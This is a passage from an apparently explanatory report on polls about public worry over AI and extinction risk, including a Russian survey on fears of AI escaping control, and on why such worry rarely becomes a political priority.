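Good polls on extinction are much harder to find for other countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and early 2025. Almost none of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Of the studies reviewed, 28 percent covered the United States, between 9 and 10 percent each covered Germany and the United Kingdom, 8 percent covered China, and 6 percent covered Japan.

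Researchers studying British, German and Japanese opinion on AI have mostly asked about AI in general or about particular uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Biały's team found that acceptance depends heavily on the use. People tend to be more comfortable with AI that helps a doctor than with AI that replaces human judgement or carries out surveillance. Answers like these don't show what people think about the risk of extinction.

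Between 3 and 6 November 2026, the pollster Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in Russia online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reported that more than 60 percent called them justified, but its own figures of 18 percent "definitely" and 41 percent "rather" add up to 59. Another 31 percent called the fears exaggerated, and 10 percent couldn't say. The question is well balanced because it offers both views. The result is close to the 63 percent of Americans who told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control.

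Worry rose with age in Russia, from 49 percent of people under 30 to 68 percent of those over 60. In the ABC poll, younger Americans were more negative, with 65 percent of those under 30 calling AI bad for society compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. The questions differ too much to prove that attitudes vary with age differently in the two countries, but the results are a reason not to assume that American patterns hold elsewhere.

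People in many countries seem to give AI risk low priority. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) found that people in 107 countries and areas most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's most pressing problem.

### Why worry has not become a priority

SmarterArticles finds it odd that most people say AI may destroy humanity and then carry on as usual. Its most exact measure of this inaction is the turnout at a march in London on 28 February 2026. About 300 people took part in what the organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. That is a tiny number, but the march came six months before the September warnings, so it can't show how people reacted to them.

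The gap is also not very surprising. Climate change has been in the news for decades and has a much larger protest movement than AI risk has, yet it still came last on Gallup's list. A family that can't afford its rent has a good reason to vote on the cost of living first. Pollsters don't seem to have asked worried people why they don't treat extinction as a priority, so the evidence for more specific explanations is indirect.

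Distance is the explanation with the least data. POLITICO asked about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, and a person may agree while imagining something two centuries away. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample about the next ten years and the other half about any time in the future. Chapman's results suggest that distance isn't the whole explanation, because world war was the second-greatest fear on the list, and most Americans have never experienced one.

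There is better evidence that people have no obvious way to act on their concerns. In July 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, and in the ABC poll 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A worried voter therefore has no clear party to support and little faith that writing to a company would help.

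A planned data centre has an address, a planning meeting and a local official who can refuse permission, and Marketplace describes opposition to data centres hardening in communities across party lines. This fits the idea that people act when they can see how, but doesn't prove it, because data centres also differ from extinction risk in affecting people now, through noise and electricity bills.

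CBS found that most Americans think the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China does. CBS attributed the low support for stopping AI completely to this belief and to hopes for medical discoveries. That is plausible, but the published account doesn't show whether the people who worry most about China are the ones who oppose slowing down. The belief would also explain why only 12 percent chose stopping better than it would explain why people give AI low priority, because a person could think the race with China makes AI the most important issue.

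Everyday use of AI has the most data, but all of it is correlational. In the Yahoo poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In the ABC poll, more people called AI good for themselves (50 percent) than good for society (42 percent). Chapman found that heavy users of AI worry about it less. Daily chatbot use may calm people, or people who were never worried may use chatbots more. Marketplace's reporter said he couldn't tell which from the data. Following the same people as they start using AI would help separate the two explanations.
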